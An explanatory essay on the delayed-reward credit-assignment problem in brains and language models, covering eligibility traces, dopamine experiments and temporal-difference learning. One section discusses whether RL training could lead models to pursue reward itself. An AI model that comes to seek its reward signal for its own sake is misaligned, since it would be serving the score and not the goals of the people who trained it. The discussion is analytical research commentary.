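# Delayed reward in brains and language models, and what it suggests about how trained models form values

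## The problem of delayed reward in animals and language models

Animals and many computer programs learn by trial and error, coming to repeat whatever has brought them reward. The reward often arrives after the learner has done several other things, and nothing about it shows which action earned it. Working out which earlier activity deserves credit or blame for a later outcome is called the problem of temporal credit assignment. It arises both for a mouse looking for food and for a language model in training, though they deal with it in very different ways.

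A mouse exploring an open box turns left, rears, sniffs at a corner, turns left again and runs. A few seconds after one of these movements, a food pellet drops, and the mouse has to work out which movement to repeat. Even in an empty box, there are many candidates. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) fitted mice with wireless motion sensors and sorted each animal's spontaneous behaviour into about 35 kinds of movement. Many of the candidates also resemble the movement that led to the reward, and the delay before the reward can vary, with the mouse making other movements in between.

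A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose its developers give it a competition mathematics problem. The model writes out pages of working, and a checking program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives the whole response a single score. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the length of such responses at around 500 tokens for easy school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition ones. Attempts are longer still when the model works as an agent, running code and calling other software tools over many turns. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an attempt fails because of one bad tool call on the third turn, a training method that scores only the whole attempt will penalise dozens of sound later steps just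 as heavily.

Psychologists studied the problem long before language models existed. Clark Hull named it the distal reward problem, as *Rare Neural Correlations Implement Robotic Conditioning with Delayed Rewards and Disturbances* recounts, and the animals in Thorndike's and Pavlov's experiments were already solving versions of it. In computing, the usual starting point is a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who observed that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe the task as learning from limited experience how much an action influences an outcome, when luck also affects that outcome. They illustrate it with a toy world in which an agent makes several choices in a row and only the first determines whether it reaches the rewarded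 square. The later choices come closer to the reward but don't affect whether the agent gets it, so in this world a learner that always credited its most recent action would credit the wrong one.

### Which moment, and which connection

Suppose the mouse does somehow credit the right turn. Something inside it must still change so that the turn comes more readily next time, and a great many cells took part in producing it. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, sets the two problems side by side. Temporal credit assignment shares out credit among the actions in a sequence. Structural credit assignment shares out the credit for one action among the internal components that could have helped to produce it. Roughly, one asks which moment mattered and the other asks which connection. (Usage varies. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment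 Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, uses "structural" for the problem of learning which of several visible cues predicted the reward, which is a question about the world and not about wiring.)

In a brain, the components are neurons, which signal with electrical pulses, and synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. Learning depends on changes in the strength of synapses. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) stress in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* that the pulses last a few milliseconds, while actions such as reaching for an object take seconds. Friedrich, Urbanczik and Senn (2011) note in *Spatio-Temporal Credit Assignment in Neuronal Population Learning* that a single decision is the sum of many tiny events at many synapses. The link between any one synapse and the reward is therefore weak, because the synapse had only a small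 share in the decision and several other decisions may have followed before the reward arrived.

A language model also consists of connected units, and the strengths of its connections are numbers called weights. Training settles the structural question with backpropagation, which *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) treats as the standard example of structural credit assignment. Backpropagation works backwards through the network from its output and calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the quantity that the developers are training on. The result is exact for the weights, but it does not by itself settle which of the model's tokens deserved the credit. The model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 23,000 tokens on each problem of a 2025 American mathematics competition.

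Brains have no obvious equivalent of backpropagation, which, as Gerstner and colleagues explain, needs a separate error signal for each neuron and a finely tuned feedback circuit to deliver it. The brain's best-known teaching signals are neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that reach large regions at once and alter how neurons there respond and learn. Such a broad signal cannot single out a synapse, and *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* points out that crediting every synapse alike would make learning very inefficient. Some local record must therefore identify which synapses to credit. The leading candidate is the eligibility trace, a fading mark at a synapse that was recently active. Brains and language models are thus more alike in when feedback arrives, since both may have to learn from a single late signal, than in how it reaches individual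 connections.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, and neuroscientists have borrowed much of its language. The reward is a number that scores what the learner did. The policy is the rule the learner uses to pick its next action in a given situation. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. When a language model answers a question, the model is the policy, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the next token is the action, and the episode runs from the prompt to the final score. For an agent that works over many turns, Zhang treats the whole response on each turn as the action, and the training method then has to assign credit to both the right turn and the right tokens within it.

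A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Most of what the model can do comes from this stage. In RL fine-tuning, which follows, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring system rates them, and the training process uses the scores to change the weights. In early versions, the score came from a second network trained on human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it now often comes from checking whether the final answer is right.

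Many learners also use a critic, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from the present situation. The online essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* explains this with a standard laboratory case. An experimenter repeatedly lights a red lamp exactly three seconds before giving a hungry mouse a food pellet. With practice, the mouse's dopamine neurons respond more to the lamp and less to the pellet. Researchers usually interpret the dopamine response as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. The lamp raises the mouse's expectation of reward, so the pellet produces little error when it arrives. A rise in expectation can therefore drive some learning before a delayed reward arrives. As Stolyarova describes, intermediate steps toward a goal become significant in themselves and can then reinforce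 the choices that led to them. Some RL fine-tuning methods train a critic alongside the model, while others don't use one.

### Reward, predicted reward and values

RL researchers call the critic's estimate a "value", which is confusing because in everyday speech a person's values are something else. Consider someone who has never taken heroin, expects that it would feel wonderful, and does not want any. The reward signal is whatever teaching signal the drug would set off in that person's brain, and it has never occurred. The prediction that heroin would be highly rewarding already exists, and it is the kind of estimate a critic produces. The refusal reflects a third thing, the person's values, which are dispositions (stable tendencies to act or reason in certain ways) that favour some outcomes over others across many situations.

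A reader of *Human preferences as RL critic values* objected to its central proposal that human preferences are largely a critic's estimates. The reader argued that if someone could separate a person's reward circuitry from the rest of the brain, the circuitry would rate heroin highly and would lack the information that the person does not want it. In the reader's view, that information is in the parts of the brain that choose actions, and it comes from the life the person has led. The author answered that the critic also gives withdrawal and squalor a very low estimate, so if those consequences come to mind, the total comes out against the drug.

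That answer keeps a link between the critic and the choice, but the decision now depends on which consequences the person happens to think of, and that is not itself an estimate of reward. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues from this kind of gap, using the example of Masha, a convinced atheist who grew up keeping Jewish religious law. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might well have chosen a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that some of a person's values lie in how she divides up the possibilities before she compares them, and that identifying values with reward, or with expected reward, leaves this part out.

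The reward signal can also differ from what an agent wants. In textbook RL, the same number trains the learner and is what the ideal learner maximises. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that these roles are separate in people. People regard compulsive scrolling as a problem even though it keeps delivering reward, and someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories can want it less without having tasted anything. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals serve as evidence about what is worth having, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. This philosophical proposal has no experimental support yet, but the separation does not depend on it. Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* draws a similar distinction by considering how an engineer might build a planning agent. In Byrnes's picture, the reward signal keeps adjusting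 what the agent wants, but the agent wants things in its model of the world, such as food or friendship. The agent may or may not want the reward signal itself.

Nobody has shown that the feeling of pleasure is the brain's reward signal, and Byrnes doubts that the relation between them is simple. In the heroin case, "expects it to feel good" is therefore only a rough description of what a critic computes.

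For a language model, the reward signal is the score, and the critic, if there is one, is an estimate that the training software uses. A model's values, if it has any, are dispositions that show in what it does across many situations; the word does not imply feelings. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* adds that the model never sees its score, so training with reward is more like breeding from the dogs that sit than giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. A mouse tastes its pellet, and ordinarily nothing in a model's input corresponds to that taste. The contrast can be overstated, though, because the mouse does not observe the changes in its synapses.

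### From a credit rule to a disposition

A credit rule is the procedure a learner uses to divide credit for an outcome among its earlier activities. Since the rule determines which of the learner's computations grow stronger, it should have some effect on the kind of learner that results. The question is which stable tendencies we should expect training to leave behind, given a particular credit rule and the learner's internal activity before the reward.

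Stolyarova reviews work on monkeys showing that a change in how an animal assigns credit for rewards can change what it does later, even when the rewards stay the same. An animal can credit the choice that produced a reward, whatever it did shortly before the reward, or whatever it has been doing often while rewards were plentiful. Healthy people show both of the first two tendencies. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, could no longer tie a reward to the choice that had produced it and relied on timing and frequency instead. The experiment involved simple choices for immediate gain, which are far from anything worth calling a value.

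The other half of the question is what was going on inside the learner. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends and enjoys it. If the thoughts leading up to the first bite were about the friends and the nearness of the restaurant, the reward strengthens those thoughts. If the person was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward strengthens that thought, and the person becomes a little more inclined to pursue reward itself. The evening would look the same to an onlooker in both cases. Turner admits that descriptions of this kind may fit a neural network badly, since a change to millions of weights need not correspond to any thought that English can express. Only measurements on models can resolve this serious reservation.

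### What an analogy with brains can show

Turner doubts that trained systems will generally come to care about reward for its own sake, but acknowledges that some people care about it strongly and many seem to care a little. Turner considers this the strongest evidence for the opposing view. People are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant sense, so we cannot rule out that trained systems could also come to care about reward. But the human example does not show that this outcome is common, or that it would be common in a different kind of learner.

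A more specific prediction about language models has to rest on a feature they share with animals. If animals tend to repeat a useless movement because a trace of it had not yet faded when food arrived, that gives no reason to expect a similar habit in a model whose training involves no fading trace. The animal evidence is also narrow. *Human preferences as RL critic values* supports the comparison but acknowledges that the good recordings come mostly from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead, and that there are no direct data on how the brain's critic handles abstract ideas. Many of the dispositions people worry about in language models, such as honesty, are abstract.

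Animals and language models also receive different kinds of reward. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) traces the reinforcing power of food to signals that arise inside the body after swallowing, with earlier signals serving as proxies. The strength of these bodily signals depends on what the animal currently needs, whereas the reward from a program that checks a model's answers to mathematics problems does not depend on any need in the model.

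Pretraining is probably the biggest difference between animals and language models here. A language model enters RL fine-tuning with habits of reasoning learned from a vast amount of human writing, some of it about rewards and about machines that pursue them. If credit goes to whatever computations were active before the score, then pretraining does much to determine which computations can be strengthened. Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model changes those initial computations in a way he had not tried to analyse in the essay. Experiments on mice cannot supply that analysis, because mice have not learned from human writing.

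## Eligibility traces at the synapse

According to the eligibility-trace hypothesis, recent activity marks a synapse without changing its strength. If a reward signal then arrives before the mark fades, the synapse's strength undergoes a lasting change. Theorists worked with this idea for decades before anyone measured such a trace in a mammal's brain. The measurements broadly support the hypothesis, although traces vary between brain regions more than the early models assumed.

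### The two equations

The model extends an older rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, under which the connection between two neurons changes when both are active together. Consider a synapse that carries signals from a presynaptic (sending) neuron to a postsynaptic (receiving) one. Gerstner and colleagues describe it with two equations, which without their subscripts are:

de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

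dw/dt = e M(t)

In the equation for the eligibility trace, e, x is the activity of the presynaptic neuron and y is the state of the postsynaptic neuron, such as its voltage. The functions f and g convert these into numbers, and η is a learning rate. Because the model multiplies the two numbers, activity on one side alone adds nothing to the trace. The term −e/τ makes the trace fade. Without further joint activity, a trace that starts at 1 falls to exp(−t/τ) after t seconds, so the time constant τ is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

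However large the trace, the strength of the synapse, w, changes only when the third factor, M, is nonzero. When M is positive, a synapse with a positive trace grows stronger in proportion to that trace, and when M is negative it grows weaker. M has the same value at every synapse the signal reaches. In models of reward learning, M is usually a reward prediction error.

The trace therefore has to provide the selectivity. Only a small share of synapses have both neurons active at the same moment, and much of that joint activity is unrelated to the reward. Over many trials, however, only synapses whose traces regularly coincide with reward strengthen consistently.

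Researchers still use the model in much this form. Maoutsa (2025), in *Meta-learning three-factor plasticity rules for structured credit assignment with sparse feedback*, trains simulated networks that receive a reward only at the end of each episode. Every synapse builds up a trace during the episode, and the update then multiplies that trace by the difference between the reward and a running average of past rewards. (Policy-gradient methods, the family to which much RL fine-tuning belongs, contain a term of a similar kind.)

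The idea goes back at least to a model that Crow described in words in 1968. Klopf, and later Sutton and Barto, used the term "eligibility", and Gerstner and colleagues credit Barto with the phrase "three factors". Some early papers, including Klopf's, leave unclear whether presynaptic activity alone could set a trace. Barto's later versions required activity on both sides of the synapse. The same disagreement has since come up over experiments on the hippocampus.

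Izhikevich (2007) describes the difficulty in *Solving the Distal Reward Problem through Linkage of STDP and Dopamine Signaling*. By the time a reward arrives, the firing pattern that led to it has gone, and all the neurons and synapses have been active in the meantime. It is not obvious why any record of the pattern would survive that later activity.

Izhikevich's answer relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a form of Hebbian learning in which the order of firing matters. Typically, a synapse strengthens if the presynaptic neuron fires just before the postsynaptic one and weakens if it fires just after, while spikes further apart have little effect. *Example* (Dumas, 2018), which re-creates part of the model in code, sets the time constants at 20 milliseconds for pairs of spikes, one second for the trace and 0.2 seconds for dopamine. Ordinary firing during the wait seldom repeats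 the precise sequence at the same synapse, so it disturbs the trace only slightly. In the simulated network, a network-wide dopamine signal could then strengthen the right synapses if it came within Izhikevich's "critical period of a few seconds".

### How long a trace should last

Gerstner and colleagues illustrate the choice of time constant with a baby reaching for a bottle of milk. Each attempt takes about a second, and only the third succeeds. Suppose that one of the wrong grasps happened 3 seconds before the milk arrived and the right one 0.5 seconds before. If each grasp set a trace of size 1 at the synapses that produced it, the equation for the trace gives the amount left when the reward comes:

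| Time constant τ | Wrong grasp, 3 s before reward | Right grasp, 0.5 s before reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | practically 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 s | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 10 s | 0.74 | 0.95 |

With a time constant of a tenth of a second, the trace of the right grasp has almost vanished, so the baby learns almost nothing from its success. With a time constant of ten seconds, the wrong grasp gets more than three-quarters as much credit as the right one. One second is a reasonable compromise, since the right grasp gets about twelve times as much credit as the wrong one and most of its trace remains.

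Shortening the time constant τ always improves the ratio between the two grasps' traces, but it also leaves less of either trace for the reward to act on. For these delays, the difference between the traces is largest when τ is about 1.4 seconds. Gerstner and colleagues arrive at a similar time constant, between 200 milliseconds and 2 seconds, by considering how long an elementary action lasts.

Repetition corrects some of the errors. If the baby's failed grasps differ each time, none of them gathers much credit. But if the same clumsy reach regularly comes just before the successful one, the rule strengthens it every time the milk arrives, because the trace reflects only how recently the synapses were active. The rule weakens the clumsy reach only when it also occurs on attempts that turn out worse than expected.

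Modellers chose time constants of about a second because learning seemed to need them. As Gerstner and colleagues acknowledge, this was an assumption, and before 2015 there was very little data on how long real traces last. In mammals, most of the evidence since then comes from brain slices, thin sections of tissue kept alive in a dish. There, experimenters can control the activity of both neurons and the timing of the chemical signal, which is very hard to do in a moving animal.

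### The striatum, in slices and in behaving mice

The striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions, is an obvious place to look because it receives a dense supply of dopamine. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, Yagishita and colleagues (2014) studied spines, the tiny protrusions on which synapses sit, in slices of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. They used a laser to release glutamate, the chemical that presynaptic neurons use to excite their targets, beside a single spine, then immediately made the postsynaptic neuron fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times in one second, and at various moments they also used light to make dopamine fibres fire for about a third of a second. After 15 rounds, they measured the spine's volume, which indicates the synapse's strength.

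Pairing without dopamine left the spine unchanged. Dopamine had the most effect when it began 0.6 seconds after the start of the pairings, and it still had some effect when it began one second after they had ended. It did nothing if it began a second before the pairings or four seconds after they ended. (The authors' own figure for the window, 0.3 to 2 seconds, counts from the start of the pairings.)

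When dopamine arrives during the pairings, the activity is still under way, so no trace is needed to explain the result. Evidence for a trace must therefore come from dopamine that arrives later, and researchers interpret that part of the experiment differently. Gerstner and colleagues count the effect at one second as evidence of a trace. But *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* (Shindou, Shindou and colleagues, 2018) describes the same experiment as showing no strengthening once the glutamate activity had stopped.

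Shindou and colleagues used slices from a different part of the striatum. They stimulated fibres from the cortex, then 10 milliseconds later made the postsynaptic neuron fire three times, and repeated this pairing 60 times at ten-second intervals. Without dopamine, this weakened synapses by about a third in the type of neuron they focused on. They then used flashes of ultraviolet light to release short pulses of dopamine from an inactive compound. This strengthened synapses that had been active 2 seconds before the dopamine, but not those active earlier or later. The long gaps between single pairings make this better evidence for a trace than the earlier experiment. The result also suggests that the trace rises to a peak, whereas in the two-equation model it is largest at the start.

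A chemical delay might produce such a peak. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, simulated the reactions inside a spine and proposed that the enzyme AC1 detects the combination of pairing and dopamine. In their model, the pairings let calcium into the spine, and the calcium primes AC1 after about 0.3 seconds. The priming fades with a time constant of about 2 seconds, and dopamine can activate the enzyme only while it is primed. The model reproduces the measured window, but the researchers chose those two delays to fit it, and nobody knows what causes the shorter one. Gerstner and colleagues suggest a different molecule, CaMKII, as the trace itself, because it stays within the stimulated spine and its activity lasts about as long as the window.

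In *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022) tested in awake mice whether such a short window limits what an animal can learn. They held each mouse's head still, played a half-second tone, and delivered a drop of sweetened water directly to its mouth. Within a session of 200 trials, the mice learned to lick in response to the tone alone if the water came up to one second after the tone began. They did not learn if the water came two seconds after the tone began, or before the tone.

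To rule out the possibility that the limit arose somewhere between the ear and the striatum, the researchers replaced the tone with half a second of light that directly stimulated nerve fibres entering the nucleus accumbens. They found the same window. Mice that had failed to learn with a two-second delay succeeded the next day with a one-second delay, so the stimulation must have been working. Blocking CaMKII in the nucleus accumbens prevented the learning, but blocking it in the prefrontal cortex did not.

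The match with the slices is impressive, but nobody observed a trace in these mice. There were only 5 to 11 animals at each delay, so the one-second limit is approximate. When the water came at the end of a one-second tone, the learning narrowly missed statistical significance, even though the same interval between the start of the tone and the water had worked with the shorter tone. The mice also got the water whatever they did, so the experiment tested learning that a cue predicts a reward, which is simpler than working out which of several movements earned it.

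### Separate traces in the cortex

In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, researchers have found one kind of trace for strengthening synapses and another for weakening them. In *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, He, Huertas and colleagues (2015) recorded from slices of visual and prefrontal cortex. (LTP and LTD, long-term potentiation and long-term depression, are lasting increases and decreases in synaptic strength.) They stimulated two sets of fibres leading to the same neuron, one set 10 milliseconds before the neuron fired a burst and the other 10 milliseconds after. Two hundred such pairings alone did not change the strength of the synapses. A ten-second puff of norepinephrine immediately afterwards strengthened only the synapses that had been active before the burst, and a puff of serotonin weakened only those active after it. Neither chemical had a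 lasting effect on synapses that had not gone through the pairings.

When He and colleagues delayed the puff by 5 seconds, strengthening fell by about half, and at 10 seconds it was gone. The trace for weakening had disappeared by 5 seconds. Dopamine had no effect in the visual cortex, but in the prefrontal cortex it strengthened synapses as norepinephrine did. So the third factor is not always dopamine, and which chemicals can fill that role depends on the brain region.

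A ten-second puff at high concentration is unlike anything in a normal brain, so the researchers also made the slices release their own norepinephrine or serotonin, using one second of light pulses after each of 40 pairings. The results were the same. Synapses given the same pairings, but offset from the light by ten seconds, did not change, and neither did synapses where the release came before the pairings. *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces* later extended these findings from slices to the visual cortex of living mice. It also notes that the first experimental demonstration of a synaptic eligibility trace came from insects.

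Using two traces may help stop learning once the animal has learned the association. Huertas, Schwettmann and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stable reinforcement learning via temporal competition between LTP and LTD traces* that a rule with one trace has no way to do this. Modellers usually address the problem by assuming that the brain suppresses the reward signal once the reward is expected.

He and colleagues simulated an alternative in which a synapse changes according to the strengthening trace minus the weakening trace at the moment of reward. The weakening trace can grow larger but fades sooner. If the network's response to a cue dies away well before the reward, mostly the strengthening trace is left, so the connections grow stronger and the response lasts longer next time. Once the response lasts almost until the reward, the weakening trace is still large enough to cancel the strengthening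 one, and the connections stop changing. The simulated network thus learns how long to wait for a reward. Recordings from slices cannot show whether the cortex of a living animal does the same.

### The hippocampus and the hour-long tag

In the hippocampus, a region essential for memory of places and events, the window can be longer, and dopamine can turn the weakening of a synapse into strengthening. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, worked with slices from young mice. They made the postsynaptic neuron fire 20 milliseconds before each presynaptic signal, 100 times over about eight minutes, which normally weakens the synapse. If they washed dopamine over the slice within a minute of the last pairing, the synapse reached about 169% of its original strength. Dopamine applied ten minutes after the last pairing only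 cancelled the weakening, and after thirty minutes it had no effect.

The reversal also required continued stimulation of the synapse while the dopamine was present. Brzosko and colleagues argue that a one-second window in the striatum cannot explain how rats, pigeons, monkeys and people learn from longer delays, and that a process like this one might help explain it. But the dopamine stayed on the slice for ten minutes or more, whereas natural bursts last about a second or less. Partly for this reason, Gerstner and colleagues suspect that the experiment is more relevant to how synapses stabilise than to how an animal links its actions to later rewards.

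Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, found that a mouse's neuron can start firing at a particular spot after a single trial. A plateau potential, a long surge of voltage within the neuron, triggers this change by strengthening inputs that were active seconds earlier. In brain slices, five pairings of a burst of input with a plateau potential greatly strengthened the input, even when the burst had ended one or two seconds before the plateau began. In a running animal, the strengthened inputs can cover about the last half-metre of its path, which takes several seconds to run, so the neuron can begin to fire well before the animal reaches the place where the plateau occurred.

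Here too it is uncertain what sets the trace. Bittner and colleagues classify the process as non-Hebbian because the inputs played no part in making the neuron fire. Gerstner and colleagues reply that many inputs arriving together had already raised the neuron's voltage by about 10 millivolts, and that this could count as the postsynaptic factor even though it was too small to make the neuron fire. Their view can be tested, because if they are right, an input at a single synapse that hardly changes the voltage should leave no trace, and a plateau potential a second later should not strengthen that synapse. A simple backward-looking trace also does not explain why inputs that arrived after the plateau had started grew stronger.

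Researchers found the longest of these processes first. In the 1990s, experiments on brain slices by Frey and Morris, among others, led to the hypothesis of synaptic tagging and capture. In their account, joint activity strengthens a synapse within minutes and also leaves a tag that fades over about an hour. If a further signal such as dopamine arrives before the tag fades, the neuron makes new proteins that keep the synapse strong. Otherwise, the extra strength fades with the tag. Experiments on fear learning in animals fit the same time span.

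The two equations describe tagging fairly well if τ is an hour instead of a second, except that in tagging the strength of the synapse changes before the third factor arrives. An hour-long tag would hardly fade between a good grasp and a bad one, so it would be of little use for telling them apart. It is better suited to selecting which of the past hour's changes should last. Gerstner and colleagues present the hour-long tag as a possible precedent for the shorter traces, because if neurons already had such machinery, evolution could have tuned it to different speeds in different regions. They also speculate that longer traces in higher areas of the cortex might link abstract ideas that change slowly, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

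### Traces that peak at a chosen delay

Every exponential trace, however long it lasts, gives the most credit to whatever happened immediately before the reward. In *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, Frémaux and Gerstner (2016) describe this as a rule of thumb that recent choices deserve more credit than distant ones. The rule works for the baby and the bottle, where the successful grasp came last, but it misassigns credit when the learner does something irrelevant after the useful action. If the useful action always comes 3 seconds before the feedback and the irrelevant one comes half a second before it, a trace with a time constant of one second gives the useful action a credit of 0.05 and the irrelevant one 0.61. A longer time constant narrows the gap but cannot reverse it.

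Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, propose a remedy inspired by chains of chemical reactions in cells. In place of a single decaying quantity, the synapse has a series of them. Activity feeds the first, each one feeds the next, and all decay at the same rate α. The last in the series serves as the trace:

dh₁/dt = −α h₁ + (joint activity)

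dhₖ/dt = −α hₖ + hₖ₋₁, for k = 2, …, n

A brief burst of activity takes time to pass through the chain's n stages. After t seconds, the final trace is proportional to tⁿ⁻¹ exp(−αt), which starts at zero, rises and then falls. Setting α to (n − 1)/T puts the peak T seconds after the activity. With six stages and a peak at 3 seconds, the useful action in the example gets full credit and the irrelevant one gets less than 1% of that. With a single stage, the model reduces to the ordinary exponential trace.

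Adding stages narrows the peak relative to the delay. With ten stages, the curve's standard deviation is about 35% of T, or 0.35 seconds when T is one second and 3.5 seconds when T is ten. A cascade therefore also blurs events together when the delay is long, though much less than an exponential trace does.

Simulations by Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues fit this pattern. The researchers trained networks to recognise images that changed every 200 milliseconds, and delayed the error signal for each image. For handwritten digits, ordinary traces worked with delays of up to 2 seconds, or ten intervening images, but failed from 4 seconds onwards. Cascades with more stages kept accuracy high at delays of up to 10 seconds. For the harder task of classifying small photographs, ordinary traces did worse at every delay the researchers tried.

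They also trained networks by RL to play simple games. In a version of Space Invaders, the best cascade scored at most half as much as a network with a perfect memory of its past activity, even at the shortest delay tested. Successive moments in a game resemble and depend on one another, so slightly misplaced credit may do more harm there than in a stream of unrelated pictures.

Nobody has shown that synapses contain a cascade of this kind, though one could explain the trace that Shindou and colleagues found in the striatum, which peaks at about 2 seconds. In the cerebellum, which fine-tunes movement, other researchers have found synaptic changes that are greatest at a delay of 120 milliseconds. Delays there may be fairly constant, because signals take a predictable time to travel to the muscles and back through the senses. The simulations also used a fixed delay, with the cascade tuned to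 match it. But the delay varies for a mouse looking for food, and a trace with a narrow peak at 3 seconds would give almost no credit to an action that brought food after half a second.

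## What dopamine signals and when

The timing of a dopamine signal matters as well as its size. If dopamine rose only when food arrived, a synaptic trace would have to last the whole delay between the action and the food. Because dopamine also starts to rise at a cue that predicts the food, such as the red lamp, the trace only has to last from the action to the cue. The standard explanation for this earlier rise is an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. A rival account, in which the brain learns by looking back from each reward, has challenged it since 2022, and experiments published in 2026 have strengthened the challenge.

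### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton and Barto developed, is a way of training a critic. Write V(s) for the critic's estimate of the reward still to come in situation s. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Each time the learner passes from one situation to the next, the algorithm calculates an error:

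δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward received on that step. The algorithm then adds αδ to V(now), where α is the learning rate. If the estimate for the new situation is high enough, the error is positive even before any reward arrives, so the learner can correct an early estimate without waiting for the final outcome.

Suppose a tone sounds, a light follows a second later, and juice arrives a second after that. Let the juice be worth 1, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The tone comes at unpredictable moments after a long wait, so assume that the expectation just before it stays at zero. Both estimates also start at zero, and the errors then develop as follows:

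| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On the first trial only the juice produces an error, which raises V(light) to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5, which raises V(tone) to 0.25, and the error at the juice falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By the tenth trial nearly all of the error comes at the tone. The errors in each row add up to 1 because V(tone) and V(light) are each added once and subtracted once, so learning moves the error earlier without changing the total. If the juice failed to come on the eleventh trial, the error at that moment would be 0 − V(light), or almost −1.

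In this simple version, the error moves back only one step per trial. With a hundred steps between the tone and the juice, the tone would produce no error until about the hundredth trial, unless the algorithm also kept traces of earlier situations.

### Recordings from dopamine neurons

*A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast errors of this kind, firing above their baseline rate when things go better than predicted and below it when they go worse. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the theory with recordings from monkeys. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the monkey received juice, but with training the burst moved to the cue that predicted the juice. If the juice then failed to come, firing dropped at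 about the time it was due. The burst at the juice corresponds to the first row of the table, the burst at the cue to the last row, and the drop to the missed reward on trial 11.

Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, tracked how dopamine neurons' responses changed while monkeys learned which pictures led to a drink. The neurons responded more strongly to rewards the monkeys could not yet predict than to those they could. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, recorded a similar change in mice. Over five training sessions, the dopamine response shifted from water to an odour that predicted it.

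*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes a loop between dopamine neurons and a class of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the one-second learning window was found. Brief dopamine release strengthens these neurons' responses to whatever stimulus came just before it. The neurons also drive the dopamine cells, whose response is close to γ times the current input, minus the previous input. During a long, steady train of stimulation, the dopamine response settles below baseline, and lower still when the stimulation is faster. This matches the formula, in which the error is γV − V if the estimate stays at V and no reward comes. That error is negative when γ is less than 1.

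This is good evidence that the circuit can perform the subtraction, but it does not establish how much the animal learns from each reward, which is where the theory has had problems.

### Neurons with different time horizons

The dopamine system seems to use many discount factors, whereas the textbook algorithm uses one. *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, an article from Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department, describes research that Paul Masset, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They recorded from individual dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks and found that each neuron discounts future reward at its own steady rate. Some respond mainly to rewards that are close, and others to rewards much further off. Masset says researchers had previously taken this variation for noise. A group led by Joseph Paton in Lisbon ran separate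 experiments and reached the same main conclusion.

Suppose one neuron has a discount factor of 0.5 per second and another has 0.9. For a cue one second before a reward of size 1, their estimates are 0.5 and 0.9. For a cue ten seconds before, they are 0.001 and 0.35, so the first neuron would barely respond to the earlier cue, while the second would still respond clearly. A brain with both could learn from nearby and distant rewards at the same time.

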